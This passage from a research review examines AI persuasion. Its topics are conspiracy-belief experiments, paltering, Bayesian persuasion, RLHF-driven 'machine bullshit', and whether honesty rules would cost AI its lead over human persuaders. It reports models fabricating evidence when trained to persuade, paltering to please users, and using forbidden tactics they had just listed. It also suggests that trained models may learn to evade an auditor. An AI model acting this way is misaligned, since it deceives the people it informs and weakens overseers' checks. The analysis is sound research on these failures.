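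Among the three models that argued for the theory, those with a lower share of false claims persuaded people more. Claude Opus 4.6 had less than half Gemini 3 Pro's share of false claims and raised belief by 7.1 points more. If falsehoods were the main source of persuasion, the order should have been reversed.

Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, though. Even if the share of false claims had nothing to do with persuasion, three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six. Claude and Grok could also easily be equally persuasive, since the gap between them is only 2.3 points. The fourth experiment had 1,272 participants, and if the researchers split them evenly between the four models and the two sides, each model's estimate would have a margin of error of around 3 points.

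The pattern doesn't hold when GPT-4o is included. The standard version made fewer false claims than any of these three models (22.8%) and raised belief the least (11.9 points). But it is also an older model, and the researchers tested it on different people, so this doesn't show that falsehoods help either, only that the answer depends on which models are compared.

The models differ in ways that could outweigh any effect of accuracy. Claude may write clearer arguments, respond better to what a participant says or choose more believable falsehoods. The model with the lowest share of false claims may not have made the fewest false claims, if it made more claims overall than the others. To find out whether the falsehoods helped, researchers would need to test each model with and without an instruction to use only true claims, as the third experiment did with GPT-4o.

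### Which models will argue for a falsehood?

The difference between GPT-5.2 and the other three models is easier to interpret than the differences in persuasion. Models from different companies can behave in opposite ways when given the same task, so how readily they promote false theories depends largely on how developers train them.

How a model will behave can't be reliably predicted from its developer, because behavior changes between versions. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested newer models with Kowal and colleagues' method in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories and for undermining human control of AI 15–20% of the time, up from almost never for earlier models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including on far more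 harmful topics. The OpenAI and Anthropic models refused at similar rates in these tests, but their next versions differed in the conspiracy experiments, where GPT-5.2 mostly refused and Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than any other model.

Part of that contrast may come from differences in how the tests were run. Kowal and colleagues had a language model play a user who starts out strongly doubting the statement. The participants in the conspiracy experiments were people who were unsure. The instructions also differed, and small changes in wording can affect whether a model refuses.

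These results come from models instructed to argue for one side, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users will hear the same falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. A person who asks a chatbot about a rumor is much less likely to be misled than one who talks to a chatbot that someone else has instructed to promote it.

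### Corrections reversed the effect

Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory received a correction before they left. The researchers first told them that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and checked that they understood. A second AI, which had the full text of the first conversation and the first AI's instructions, then tried to refute each false claim.

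The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving participants 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they had started. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had risen from 49 to 99 finished at 10.

The correction brought people's belief in the theory slightly below its starting point, but not as low as when the AI argued against the theory from the outset. Participants who heard only the case against it finished 12.1 and 12.9 points below their starting point in the two experiments. Those who heard the case for the theory and then the correction still believed it more than this group did, by about 6 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. The correction therefore reversed the first conversation's effect only relative to where people began. The correction and the case against the theory were not equivalent conversations, however,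 because the correction concentrated on the first AI's claims and participants could end it after a single message.

The conditions were also unusually favorable for correcting people. The researchers corrected each participant within minutes and addressed exactly what that participant had heard. Someone who has just confirmed that an AI misled them may also feel they ought to lower their rating. Outside an experiment, the person who needs correcting may not know it, and perhaps nobody else has seen the conversation.

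According to the earlier version of the paper, belief also fell considerably after the correction in the third experiment, even though only about one in 17 of the constrained model's claims had been false. Refuting so few false claims can't explain much of that fall. The correction probably also worked by supplying facts that the first AI had left out, or by revealing that it had been told to persuade.

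## How can a persuader mislead with true statements only?

GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories even in its most accurate conversations. Costello and colleagues suspected that it did so by paltering, or misleading with true statements. A persuader can palter by choosing which facts to mention, leaving out their context, implying something without saying it, or sounding surer than the evidence allows.

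| Method | What the persuader says | What the listener doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting favorable facts | A letting agent mentions a flat's new kitchen, large windows and short walk to the station. | The bedroom walls are damp. |
| Omitting context | A mayor says that burglaries fell by a fifth last year. | They had doubled the year before. |
| Implying something unsaid | A buyer asks whether a car has ever had problems. The owner replies that it drives smoothly and started without trouble in last week's frost. | It failed to start twice in the past year, and a mechanic had to fix it. |
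| Overstating confidence | A man tells his friend that a restaurant is "definitely" open on Mondays, and it is. | He was guessing. |

The car example comes from experiments by Rogers and colleagues, who also cite a real case. In January 1998, President Bill Clinton told the journalist Jim Lehrer that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the sentence true.

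Overstated confidence is a borderline case. The claim about the restaurant is true, but the word "definitely" gives a false idea of how much the speaker knows. A fact-checker who scores only the claim would rate it as true.

### Picking eight facts out of twenty

Suppose that 20 facts bear on whether a new bypass will reduce a town's traffic, and that 8 of them suggest it will and 12 suggest it won't. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the facts are independent and equally strong. Each favorable fact multiplies the odds that the bypass will work by 1.5, and each unfavorable one divides them by 1.5. A listener who starts at even odds (50%) and takes each fact at face value ends up with

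odds = 1.5^(favorable facts heard − unfavorable facts heard)

and a belief of odds / (1 + odds).

| What the listener hears | Odds | Belief that the bypass will work |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 facts | 0.2 | 16% |
| 3 favorable facts | 3.4 | 77% |
| All 8 favorable facts | 25.6 | 96% |

A persuader who mentions only the eight favorable facts says nothing false, but leaves the listener almost certain that the bypass will work. Someone who heard all the facts would conclude that it will probably fail.

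A persuader who can state more true facts gains more from choosing only the favorable ones. One who knows or has time for only three favorable facts leaves the listener 77% confident, while one who can state all eight leaves them 96% confident. AI persuaders make many more claims per conversation than human experts do, so selection could give them an advantage even if they never said anything false.

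Extra facts have the opposite effect when the speaker is balanced. A speaker who mentions two favorable facts and three unfavorable ones, the same proportion as in the full set, leaves the listener 40% confident. Hearing all 20 facts lowers that to 16%, the level the full evidence supports.

The example also suggests that falsehoods help most when few true facts favor the persuader's claim. A persuader who has used all eight favorable facts and invents a ninth raises the listener's belief by only about one percentage point. If only two of the facts had been favorable, a truthful persuader could have reached 69%, and inventing six more would have raised that to 96%. Someone arguing for a false conspiracy theory is in much the same position, with few favorable facts to use. The exact figures mean little, because real listeners don't multiply odds and real facts overlap.

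### Why a suspicious listener should be harder to fool

So far the listener has treated the eight facts as if nobody had picked them. A more careful listener would ask why the speaker mentioned these facts and no others. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in a paper on warranties from the same year, showed that such suspicion can force the speaker to disclose everything.

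Suppose sellers can prove their product's quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, with a free certificate. A seller with a 10 will show the certificate. Buyers then know that a seller who shows nothing has a 9 at best, so a seller with a 9 is better off showing the certificate too. In a process economists call unravelling, the same reasoning applies to the 8, then the 7, and so on, until only a seller with a 1 has no reason to show the certificate. Buyers can therefore infer that a seller who shows nothing has a 1.

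In the bypass example, the selective speaker would fail against a listener who knows that there are 20 facts and that the speaker has all of them. When she hears only eight favorable facts, she infers that the other 12 are unfavorable and ends up at 16%, the same figure she would reach if she had heard all 20.

The argument makes several assumptions:

- The listener knows which conclusion the speaker wants her to reach.
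- The speaker can't lie, or the listener can check what he says.
- The speaker has all the facts, and the listener knows this.
- Stating a fact costs the speaker nothing, including time.
- The listener knows how many facts there are.

The last assumption is the least realistic. The table shows what happens when the listener guesses the number of facts and then reasons perfectly, treating every fact she hasn't heard as unfavorable.

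| Facts the listener thinks exist | Her belief after hearing 8 favorable ones |
|---|---|
| 8 | 96% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 12 | 84% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 24 | 4% |

A listener who believes there are only ten facts is as suspicious as she should be and still ends up at 92%. A listener who overestimates the number of facts becomes too pessimistic. People know roughly how much there is to learn about a used car, but someone discussing pension policy for the first time has little idea how many relevant facts exist.

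The other assumptions often fail too. A speaker may leave out a fact because he doesn't know it, and a listener can't easily tell ignorance from concealment. Nobody can mention everything in a ten-minute chat, so most omissions are innocent. A person who thinks a chatbot is neutral has no reason to look for what it left out.

*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a speaker who investigates in secret and has a limited ability to misreport the results. The listener, who is as skeptical as possible, still learns everything the speaker discovered, but she can't learn what the speaker chose not to investigate.

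### Persuading a judge who knows how the evidence was made

A speaker who must report everything he finds can still gain by choosing what to look for. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if the evidence raises it to at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, but he must by law report the full outcome. The judge knows all of this, including how he designed the investigation.

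If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge always acquits. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. His best design for the investigation indicates guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
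| Investigation points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the judge's belief follows from Bayes' rule:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. (At exactly 50% she has no preference, and the model assumes that she then convicts. If the investigation pointed to guilt for 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, she would have a slight preference for convicting and would convict 59.)

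The judge hasn't made a mistake. A result that points to guilt is real evidence, because it raises the chance of guilt from 30% to 50%. But following the investigation gives her the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100 (30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals), the same number as acquitting everyone. The investigation raises the prosecutor's convictions from 0 to 60.

The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts only when her belief in a defendant's guilt reaches a threshold. For 40 defendants, the investigation lowers her belief from 30% to zero, but he loses no convictions because she would have acquitted them anyway. For the other 60, it raises her belief just enough for her to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a speaker can benefit whenever the listener wouldn't already do what he wants and a small change in her belief wouldn't change her decision.

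But the prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief, which is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as before. The theory explains how designed evidence can change what rational people do, such as how they vote or whether they buy. It doesn't explain the average shifts in belief that most AI persuasion experiments measure. Those could come from facts that favor one side, or from listeners who don't allow for the persuader's selection of facts. In the first two conspiracy experiments, the AI was about equally persuasive in both directions. The facts can't have favored both sides, so many participants must have taken a one-sided argument too much at face value.

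A persuader who can hide results does even better, as long as the listener doesn't suspect it. Suppose that the prosecutor secretly runs the same investigation twice, with independent errors, and reports only one result, choosing one that points to guilt if he can. For an innocent defendant, the chance that at least one result points to guilt is 1 − (4/7)² = 67%. The prosecutor can therefore truthfully report such a result for all 30 guilty defendants and about 47 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who thinks that he investigated once will convict all 77, although only 39% of them are guilty, and her verdicts will be right in 53 cases out of 100.

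### Language models with simulated listeners

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used this theory to build a test for AI persuaders. The listener was another language model rather than a person. This model, usually the small Llama-3.1-8B, rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading the persuader's messages.

The strongest persuader, DeepSeek-R1, raised the listener's support by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62 points. Cheng and You also trained an even smaller Llama model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever it moved the listener in the intended direction. Its effect over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also became more persuasive with two other listener models that weren't used in its training, though the gain with one was small.

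Forty-five people read 149 of the conversations and judged whether the simulated listener's reactions were reasonable. On the whole they judged that they were, but this doesn't show that a person would have moved as far. The results also depended heavily on which model played the listener. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama by 0.23 points and another small model, Mistral-7B, by 1.48.

The test is weak evidence about misleading people with the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to commit to an investigation and report the outcome, whereas these persuaders wrote whatever they liked. Cheng and You describe their framework as one for truthful persuasion, but they scored the persuaders on how far opinions moved and how much the messages varied, neither of which depends on accuracy. The gains may also reflect gullible listeners more than clever design. A fully rational listener's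 belief wouldn't move toward the persuader's side on average, although the average rating could still rise somewhat because listeners had only seven ratings to choose from.

### How people palter and how others judge it

Experiments with people give clearer evidence that true statements can mislead. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a Harvard negotiation course, and 52% said they paltered (misled others with true statements) in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said they made false statements that often. Almost a third (32%) considered their paltering honest, compared with 5% for false statements.

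These percentages need some caution. They are self-reported, and Harvard revoked the tenure of one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, in May 2025. According to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025), a university investigation had concluded that she manipulated data in at least four of her studies, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about the origin of this paper's data, three of her four co-authors state that she was involved in collecting data for the survey of executives but not for the paper's other seven studies, and the fourth didn't know. Todd Rogers, the lead author, says he still has the survey's raw data and has posted it online.

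Another of the studies tested how well paltering works. In it, 80 students each negotiated the sale of a piece of land with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more to a commercial developer than to a residential one, and the students earned more real money if they sold at a higher price. Each student asked the buyer about plans for commercial development. The buyer had such plans and gave one of three kinds of answer.

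| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| True but evasive: the firm had only ever developed residential property | 8% | $46.5 million |
| False: the plan was residential | 3% | $45.2 million |

The evasive answer lowered the price by $7.2 million and the lie by $8.4 million, so paltering had about 85% of the effect of lying. The difference could be due to chance, but with only about 27 sellers per answer, the data are also compatible with the lie lowering the price by nearly $4 million more than the evasive answer did.

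The sellers asked about the buyer's plans and got an evasive answer about the firm's past. They also knew that the buyer wanted a low price, so by the logic of unravelling they should have assumed the worst. Only 8% of them, about two people, did.

When the sellers later learned the truth, they rated the honesty of buyers who had paltered at 3.0 out of 7 and of those who had lied at 2.3, again not a significant difference. They rated honest buyers at 6.0. Palterers judged themselves less harshly in another experiment, in which 98 pairs negotiated a similar sale online and the researchers told some of the buyers to palter. These buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 on average, while their sellers rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway, which suggests that many people don't regard paltering as dishonest.

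Paltering was also risky for the buyers. Those told to palter made $1.6 million more than the honest group when they reached a deal, but 15% of them failed to reach one, compared with 2% of the honest group. With failed negotiations included, the two groups earned about the same.

### Training that rewards satisfied users

Language models may learn to palter, or mislead with true statements, from their training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to write replies that people rate highly. A misleading reply can earn a high rating if the user never discovers what it left out. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) compared small Llama models before and after this kind of training. The paper takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for the truth.

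In 1,200 simulated shopping scenarios, an assistant had information about several products and the user could see only their prices. After training, more than 80% of the assistant's replies received the top satisfaction score, an increase of 48%. Paltering, which is misleading with true statements, increased by 57.8%. Claims without evidence increased by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, and vague qualifiers such as "many experts say" by 26.8%. These figures appear to be percentage points. In two broader sets of tests, paltering rose by only 7.9% and 4.1%, so the size of the effect depends on the setting.

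The assistant's false claims increased too, so it didn't switch from lying to paltering. When the cheapest product lacked the feature that the user wanted, the share of replies claiming that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

Liang and colleagues also measured indifference to truth directly, with a score they call the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between how likely the model considers a statement to be true and whether it asserts it. A score near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its beliefs (or consistently contradict them), and a score near 1 means the two are unrelated. Training raised the score by 0.285. However, the index can't distinguish a careful palterer from an honest model, because any model that asserts only what it believes will score close to 0, however selectively it chooses its statements.

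Users also made worse choices when the assistant paltered. Before training, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 units of benefit to the user, about the same as claims without evidence (0.58). After training, the loss was 0.89 for paltering and 0.53 for claims without evidence. This comparison doesn't prove that paltering caused these losses, because the assistant has the most reason to palter when the products are unsuitable, and users are then more likely to choose badly whatever it tells them.

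Instructions can increase paltering without further training. When Liang and colleagues added left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoints to political prompts, the share of Llama-3.3-70B's replies that contained paltering rose from 0% to 19%. This setup is fairly similar to a persuasion experiment, where the model has to argue for one side. Telling GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step before answering also increased paltering, by 11.5%, so reasoning first doesn't necessarily make a model more candid.

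The two models that went through the training had 7 and 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so current commercial systems may behave differently. Paltering is also hard to measure. Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labeled the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters 70% to 90% of the time. But the human raters barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 across the types of bullshit on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people can check whether a fund had strong returns, but they may still disagree about whether mentioning those returns without the risks is misleading.

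## Would an honesty rule close the gap with human persuaders?

None of the experiments described so far tested an honesty rule directly by comparing human persuaders with an AI limited to true claims on the same task. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited expert humans but didn't restrict the AI to true claims, and Costello and colleagues restricted the AI but had no human persuaders. As a rough estimate from combining their results, an honest AI might keep about half of its lead over the best human persuaders when it argues for a true conclusion, and lose the whole lead when it argues for a false one.

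### A calculation from two studies

Across the first two experiments in the expert contest, the unrestricted AI had a persuasive effect of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for the coached debaters. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o kept 85% of its effect under the truth constraint when it argued against the theories (10.98 of 12.9 points), which almost always meant arguing for a true conclusion. It kept 64% when it argued for them. The table shows how large the AI's effect in the expert contest would be if it kept the same shares.

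| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI (A) | 13.9 pp | 13.9 pp |
| Share kept under the constraint | 85% | 64% |
| AI restricted to true claims (A_h) | 11.8 pp | 8.9 pp |
| Coached debaters (H) | 9.7 pp | 9.7 pp |
| Remaining lead | 2.1 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Dependence share (D) | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The 64% figure leaves out conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory. With those included, GPT-4o kept only 38% of its effect (4.55 points out of 11.9). The AI's effect would then fall to 5.3 pp, and D would be 2.0.

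D is very sensitive to the share of its effect that the AI keeps, because the AI's lead over the coached debaters is less than a third of its total effect. If the AI loses 10% of its effect, it loses about a third of its lead, and if it keeps only 70%, it ties with the debaters. The 85% figure isn't precise enough to rule out a tie. GPT-4o's fall from 12.9 to 10.98 points could be due to chance, and the intervals around those two numbers are compatible with a share from about 65% to 111%, which puts D for true conclusions between about −0.4 and 1.1.

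The result also depends on which group of humans the AI is compared with. The next table applies the same shares to the AI's lead over each group.

| Human persuaders | Share the AI must keep to tie | Its lead at 85% | Its lead at 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 36% | 6.3 pp | 3.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 54% | 4.0 pp | 1.3 pp |
| Tournament winners | 56% | 3.7 pp | 1.0 pp |
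| Elite debaters | 64% | 2.7 pp | 0.0 pp |
| Coached debaters | 70% | 2.1 pp | −0.8 pp |

On these numbers, an honesty rule closes the gap only with championship debaters, and only for false conclusions. A campaign that replaced its canvassers with an honest AI would still be more persuasive. If the AI also abandoned false conclusions as often as GPT-4o did, it would be about as persuasive on them as an ordinary survey worker.

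### Why this is not an estimate

The calculation applies a percentage from one study to another that differs in almost every respect. The percentage comes from GPT-4o, while most of the models in the expert contest were newer and probably had more accurate information to draw on. GPT-4o was also explicitly allowed to lie before the constraint was added, whereas the AI in the expert contest could follow its instructions without lying and may have stated fewer falsehoods to begin with. Both differences suggest that the calculation overestimates how much persuasiveness the AI would lose under an honesty rule.

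The studies also measured different outcomes, belief in a conspiracy theory in one and support for a policy in the other, and only the second had a control group. A constraint might therefore not reduce both effects by the same percentage. If it reduced them by the same number of percentage points instead, the AI's effect would be 12.0 pp for true conclusions and 9.6 pp for false ones. This is close to the first result, except that the AI would tie with the coached debaters on false conclusions instead of falling slightly behind.

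A more basic problem is that the policies in the expert contest are neither true nor false, so neither column of the first table describes what the AI and the debaters argued about. The debaters also had no honesty rule, so their 9.7 pp includes any effect of their own false claims.

### Is there a general gap to close?

D is meaningful only if the AI has a lead, and older research found none on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between language models and humans from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang) had already found no overall difference across 121 experiments, though its "AI agents" included virtual assistants and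 robot journalists.

The near-zero average probably hides large differences in both directions. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. When the researchers accounted for the model, topic and format together, single messages were half a standard deviation less persuasive, relative to humans, than conversations. But they estimated five effects from 12 data points, so this result could easily be noise, as they acknowledge.

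Their search for studies ended in May 2025, before the contest with experts began. More recent results have tended to favor the models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. But an advertisement can't answer objections, so this is weak evidence of how the models compare with a person in conversation.

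The meta-analysis therefore doesn't contradict the expert contest, but it limits what we can expect an honesty rule to do. Such a rule might remove the lead that recent models have in live text conversations, but AI may have no lead over humans when each writes a single message.

### The case that the lead survives honesty

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the volume of information it can deliver. If they are right, an honesty rule would shrink that advantage only to the extent that it reduced that volume.

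There is some evidence for this beyond the correlation between claims and persuasion. In a statistical model that included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, which counts against the idea that the AI is more persuasive simply because it writes more. Participants who heard many inaccurate claims also felt they had learned as much as those who heard many accurate ones. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a rival explanation, doesn't seem to do much. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts its effect at less than one percentage point.

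The strongest argument for this position is that the AI makes more claims than it needs. Cutting it from 37 claims to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by about 2.6 percentage points per halving. If the AI deleted every false claim and replaced none of them, that rate would give the following losses.

| Share of the 37 claims that are false | Claims left | Effect lost | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 0.4 pp | 0.1 |
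| 30% | 26 | 1.3 pp | 0.3 |
| 55% | 17 | 3.0 pp | 0.7 |
| 68% | 12 | 4.2 pp | 1.0 |

Deleting the AI's wrong claims would erase its lead over the coached debaters only if about two-thirds or more of its claims were wrong. Even Grok-3, which got 55% of its claims wrong when prompted for information in the 2025 study, would be below that threshold. Deleting claims may also reduce the AI's persuasiveness less than the table suggests, because the limit that produced the 2.6 pp figure made its messages shorter and slower too.

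An early experiment suggested that a false claim can be more persuasive than a true one, contrary to the assumption behind the table. *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which Anthropic published in April 2024, tested written arguments of about 250 words on 3,832 people. The arguments covered 28 emerging policy issues, such as the regulation of AI companions. The models wrote theirs with four different prompts, and the most persuasive overall was the one that let them make up facts, statistics and sources.

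Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, was roughly as persuasive as the human writers, though they scored slightly higher. But its score was an average over all four prompts, including the one that allowed fabrication, so an honesty rule might have put it a little further behind.

Later work weakened the inference that lying made the prompt effective. Anthropic's other prompts asked for logical reasoning, rhetoric or a compelling case, but none specifically asked for facts and sources. The "deceptive" prompt may have won because its arguments contained more apparent evidence, real or not. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, telling the model to fabricate didn't make a prompt that already asked for information more persuasive, although it also barely changed the model's accuracy. The 2024 result still shows that people respond well to evidence they haven't checked, but not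 that they prefer false evidence.

### The case that the volume needs invention

Even if the volume of claims is what persuades people, an honesty rule could still make an AI much less persuasive, because it may not be able to produce so many claims without making some of them up. In the 2025 study, the three models that made the most claims each made only 16 or 17 accurate ones per conversation. If that were a fixed limit, an honest AI would drop from 37 claims to about 17 and lose roughly 70% of its lead over the coached debaters.

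The limit is probably higher than that for newer models in longer conversations. GPT-4o also made almost as many relevant claims under the truth constraint as without it, so it hadn't run out of claims to make at around 12 per conversation. But a rule strict enough to work might require the AI to check each claim before sending it. The AI in the expert contest replied in under a second, and if speed is part of its advantage, the delay would reduce that advantage even when every claim passes.

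The best evidence for this position comes from models trained to persuade. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded small language models for changing a listener's beliefs and tracked how often the models invented evidence. The listener was another language model, so the results don't show how people would respond.

In each game, a model played the prosecutor in a criminal trial from London's Old Bailey, using records from 1674 to 1913. It received a fixed list of evidence and had three messages in which to convince a simulated juror that the defendant was guilty. The juror, a larger model, stated its belief in the defendant's guilt after each message. Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 trials and tested them on another 100. They used reinforcement learning, and the reward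 was

final belief in guilt − initial belief in guilt + a small bonus for correct formatting

Nothing in it depended on whether the prosecutor told the truth, although the instructions did say "Be honest about what you present."

The training made the models much more persuasive and far less honest. Before training, the smaller model raised a stubborn juror's belief in guilt by 49 percentage points from a starting point of 10%, and the larger model raised it by 37. After training, both raised it by 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six; in a trial held before 1914, one trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub.

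The researchers also looked for 11 kinds of misconduct, which they call misaligned strategies. Some distort the facts, such as misquoting a witness, and others are coercive, such as telling the juror what probability to believe. The average number of different kinds used per game rose by more than 25%. In an analysis of 8,800 games, misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with convincing the juror, but so were some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, and the reward didn't distinguish between the two groups.

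The juror was unusually easy to lie to because its instructions said that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever he revealed was always true. A juror following those instructions has to treat an invented note as real. Real people know that persuaders sometimes lie, although participants in the expert contest rarely noticed when they were being lied to.

### Did the models know they were inventing things?

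An honesty rule that relies on a model's own knowledge won't stop errors that the model doesn't recognize. Wei and colleagues therefore collected fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each one was true of the case. They found both deception, where the model recognized that its claim was unsupported, and hallucination, where it didn't.

As training went on, the fabrications became more blatant and easier to spot, but the models became worse at spotting any given one. They also made more mistakes when the question interrupted the trial than when it came on its own. Wei and colleagues interpret this as more hallucination under pressure, but it could equally be continued deception, because admitting a fabrication would weaken the case of a model still playing the prosecutor. The rise in errors when the question came on its own is better evidence that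 training damaged the models' ability to tell fact from invention.

Extra training restored the models' ability to identify fabrications and made them almost perfect at it. It didn't make them honest, though, and they used nearly as many misaligned strategies as before.

### What honesty cost the trained models

At first, telling the models which tactics were forbidden reduced misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Fine-tuning them on 614 clean examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini helped more. But both effects faded once the researchers started rewarding persuasion alone. In some games, the models correctly listed the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning and then used them in their arguments.

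Deducting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy was the more durable remedy. The table shows how the smaller and larger models changed after 200 rounds of training with this penalty.

| Training | Misaligned strategies per game | Effect on the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden tactics and penalty | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
| The same, plus clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

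With all three measures, the models became both more persuasive and better behaved than they had been before training. The small models then struck about the same balance between the two as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Honesty still had a price. Training on persuasion alone had increased the effect on the juror by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, so the cleaner training delivered only around 40% of that gain. (The starting points differed slightly, so this is approximate.)

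The penalty also worked less well against distortion, which an honesty rule would target, than against coercion. The same model served as the juror, the auditor that counted misaligned strategies, and the source of the penalties, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to avoid what the auditor recognized. This is less worrying because human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's judgments in a sample of 30 games, some from models trained with the penalty, and the results looked similar with a different model as the juror.

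The definition of "aligned" is also lenient here. It permits framing, time pressure and appeals to what the juror already believes, and it allows a prosecutor to leave out everything that favors the defendant. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still mislead the juror with true statements.

The study is good evidence that pressure to persuade leads to fabrication unless something counteracts it, but weaker evidence that honest persuasion can't match dishonest persuasion. Once a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence has used the best items, making things up is one of the few ways left to add to the case. But an AI discussing pension policy has far more true facts to draw on.

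### The case that it depends on the conclusion

The truth constraint in the conspiracy experiments hardly affected arguments for true conclusions but severely weakened arguments for false ones. This is the most direct evidence available on how honesty affects persuasiveness, and it suggests that an honesty rule would narrow the gap with human persuaders mainly when the AI is arguing for a false conclusion.

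The same pattern appears when the honesty comes from a model's training instead of an instruction. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 63%, and refused in the rest. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points on average in these conversations, so almost any human trying to promote a conspiracy theory would have done better. GPT-5.2 was highly persuasive when told to argue against the theories.

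Another reason to expect the asymmetry is that making up facts helps most when few true facts favor the persuader, as in the bypass example, and true conclusions usually have more true evidence behind them.

But by this reasoning, the deciding factor is how many favorable facts are available, which a claim's truth only roughly predicts. Some false theories can draw on plenty of real coincidences and official lies. In the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations, the constrained model still raised belief by 5.1 points, according to revised figures in the latest version of the conspiracy paper. There is also little evidence that a layperson would find convincing for some true conclusions.

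Considering the supply of true facts also partly reconciles the three positions. An AI with plenty of true facts on its side can say just as much honestly and should keep most of its lead. An AI with few has to say less or make things up. Most political arguments probably belong in the first group, because policy disputes rarely last long unless both sides have some facts to cite. If so, an honesty rule would reduce AI's advantage least in politics, where people worry most about AI persuasion. No experiment has tested this, because the one study with a truth constraint dealt only with conspiracy theories.

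### An experiment that would decide it

The deciding experiment would need questions that have a known answer but leave many people unsure, such as disputed historical events or health claims. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to hear the case for the true answer or the false one, from one of five persuaders:

1. An unrestricted AI
2. An AI that may use only true claims
3. An unrestricted AI that may make only as many claims as the second one does
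4. Unrestricted humans
5. Humans who may use only true claims

The experiment would have ten groups, one for each combination of two conclusions and five persuaders. A fact-checking system would examine every message before the participant saw it. If a restricted persuader made a false claim, the system would return the message for rewriting. It would release unrestricted persuaders' messages unchanged after a similar delay, so that speed didn't differ between restricted and unrestricted persuaders of the same kind.

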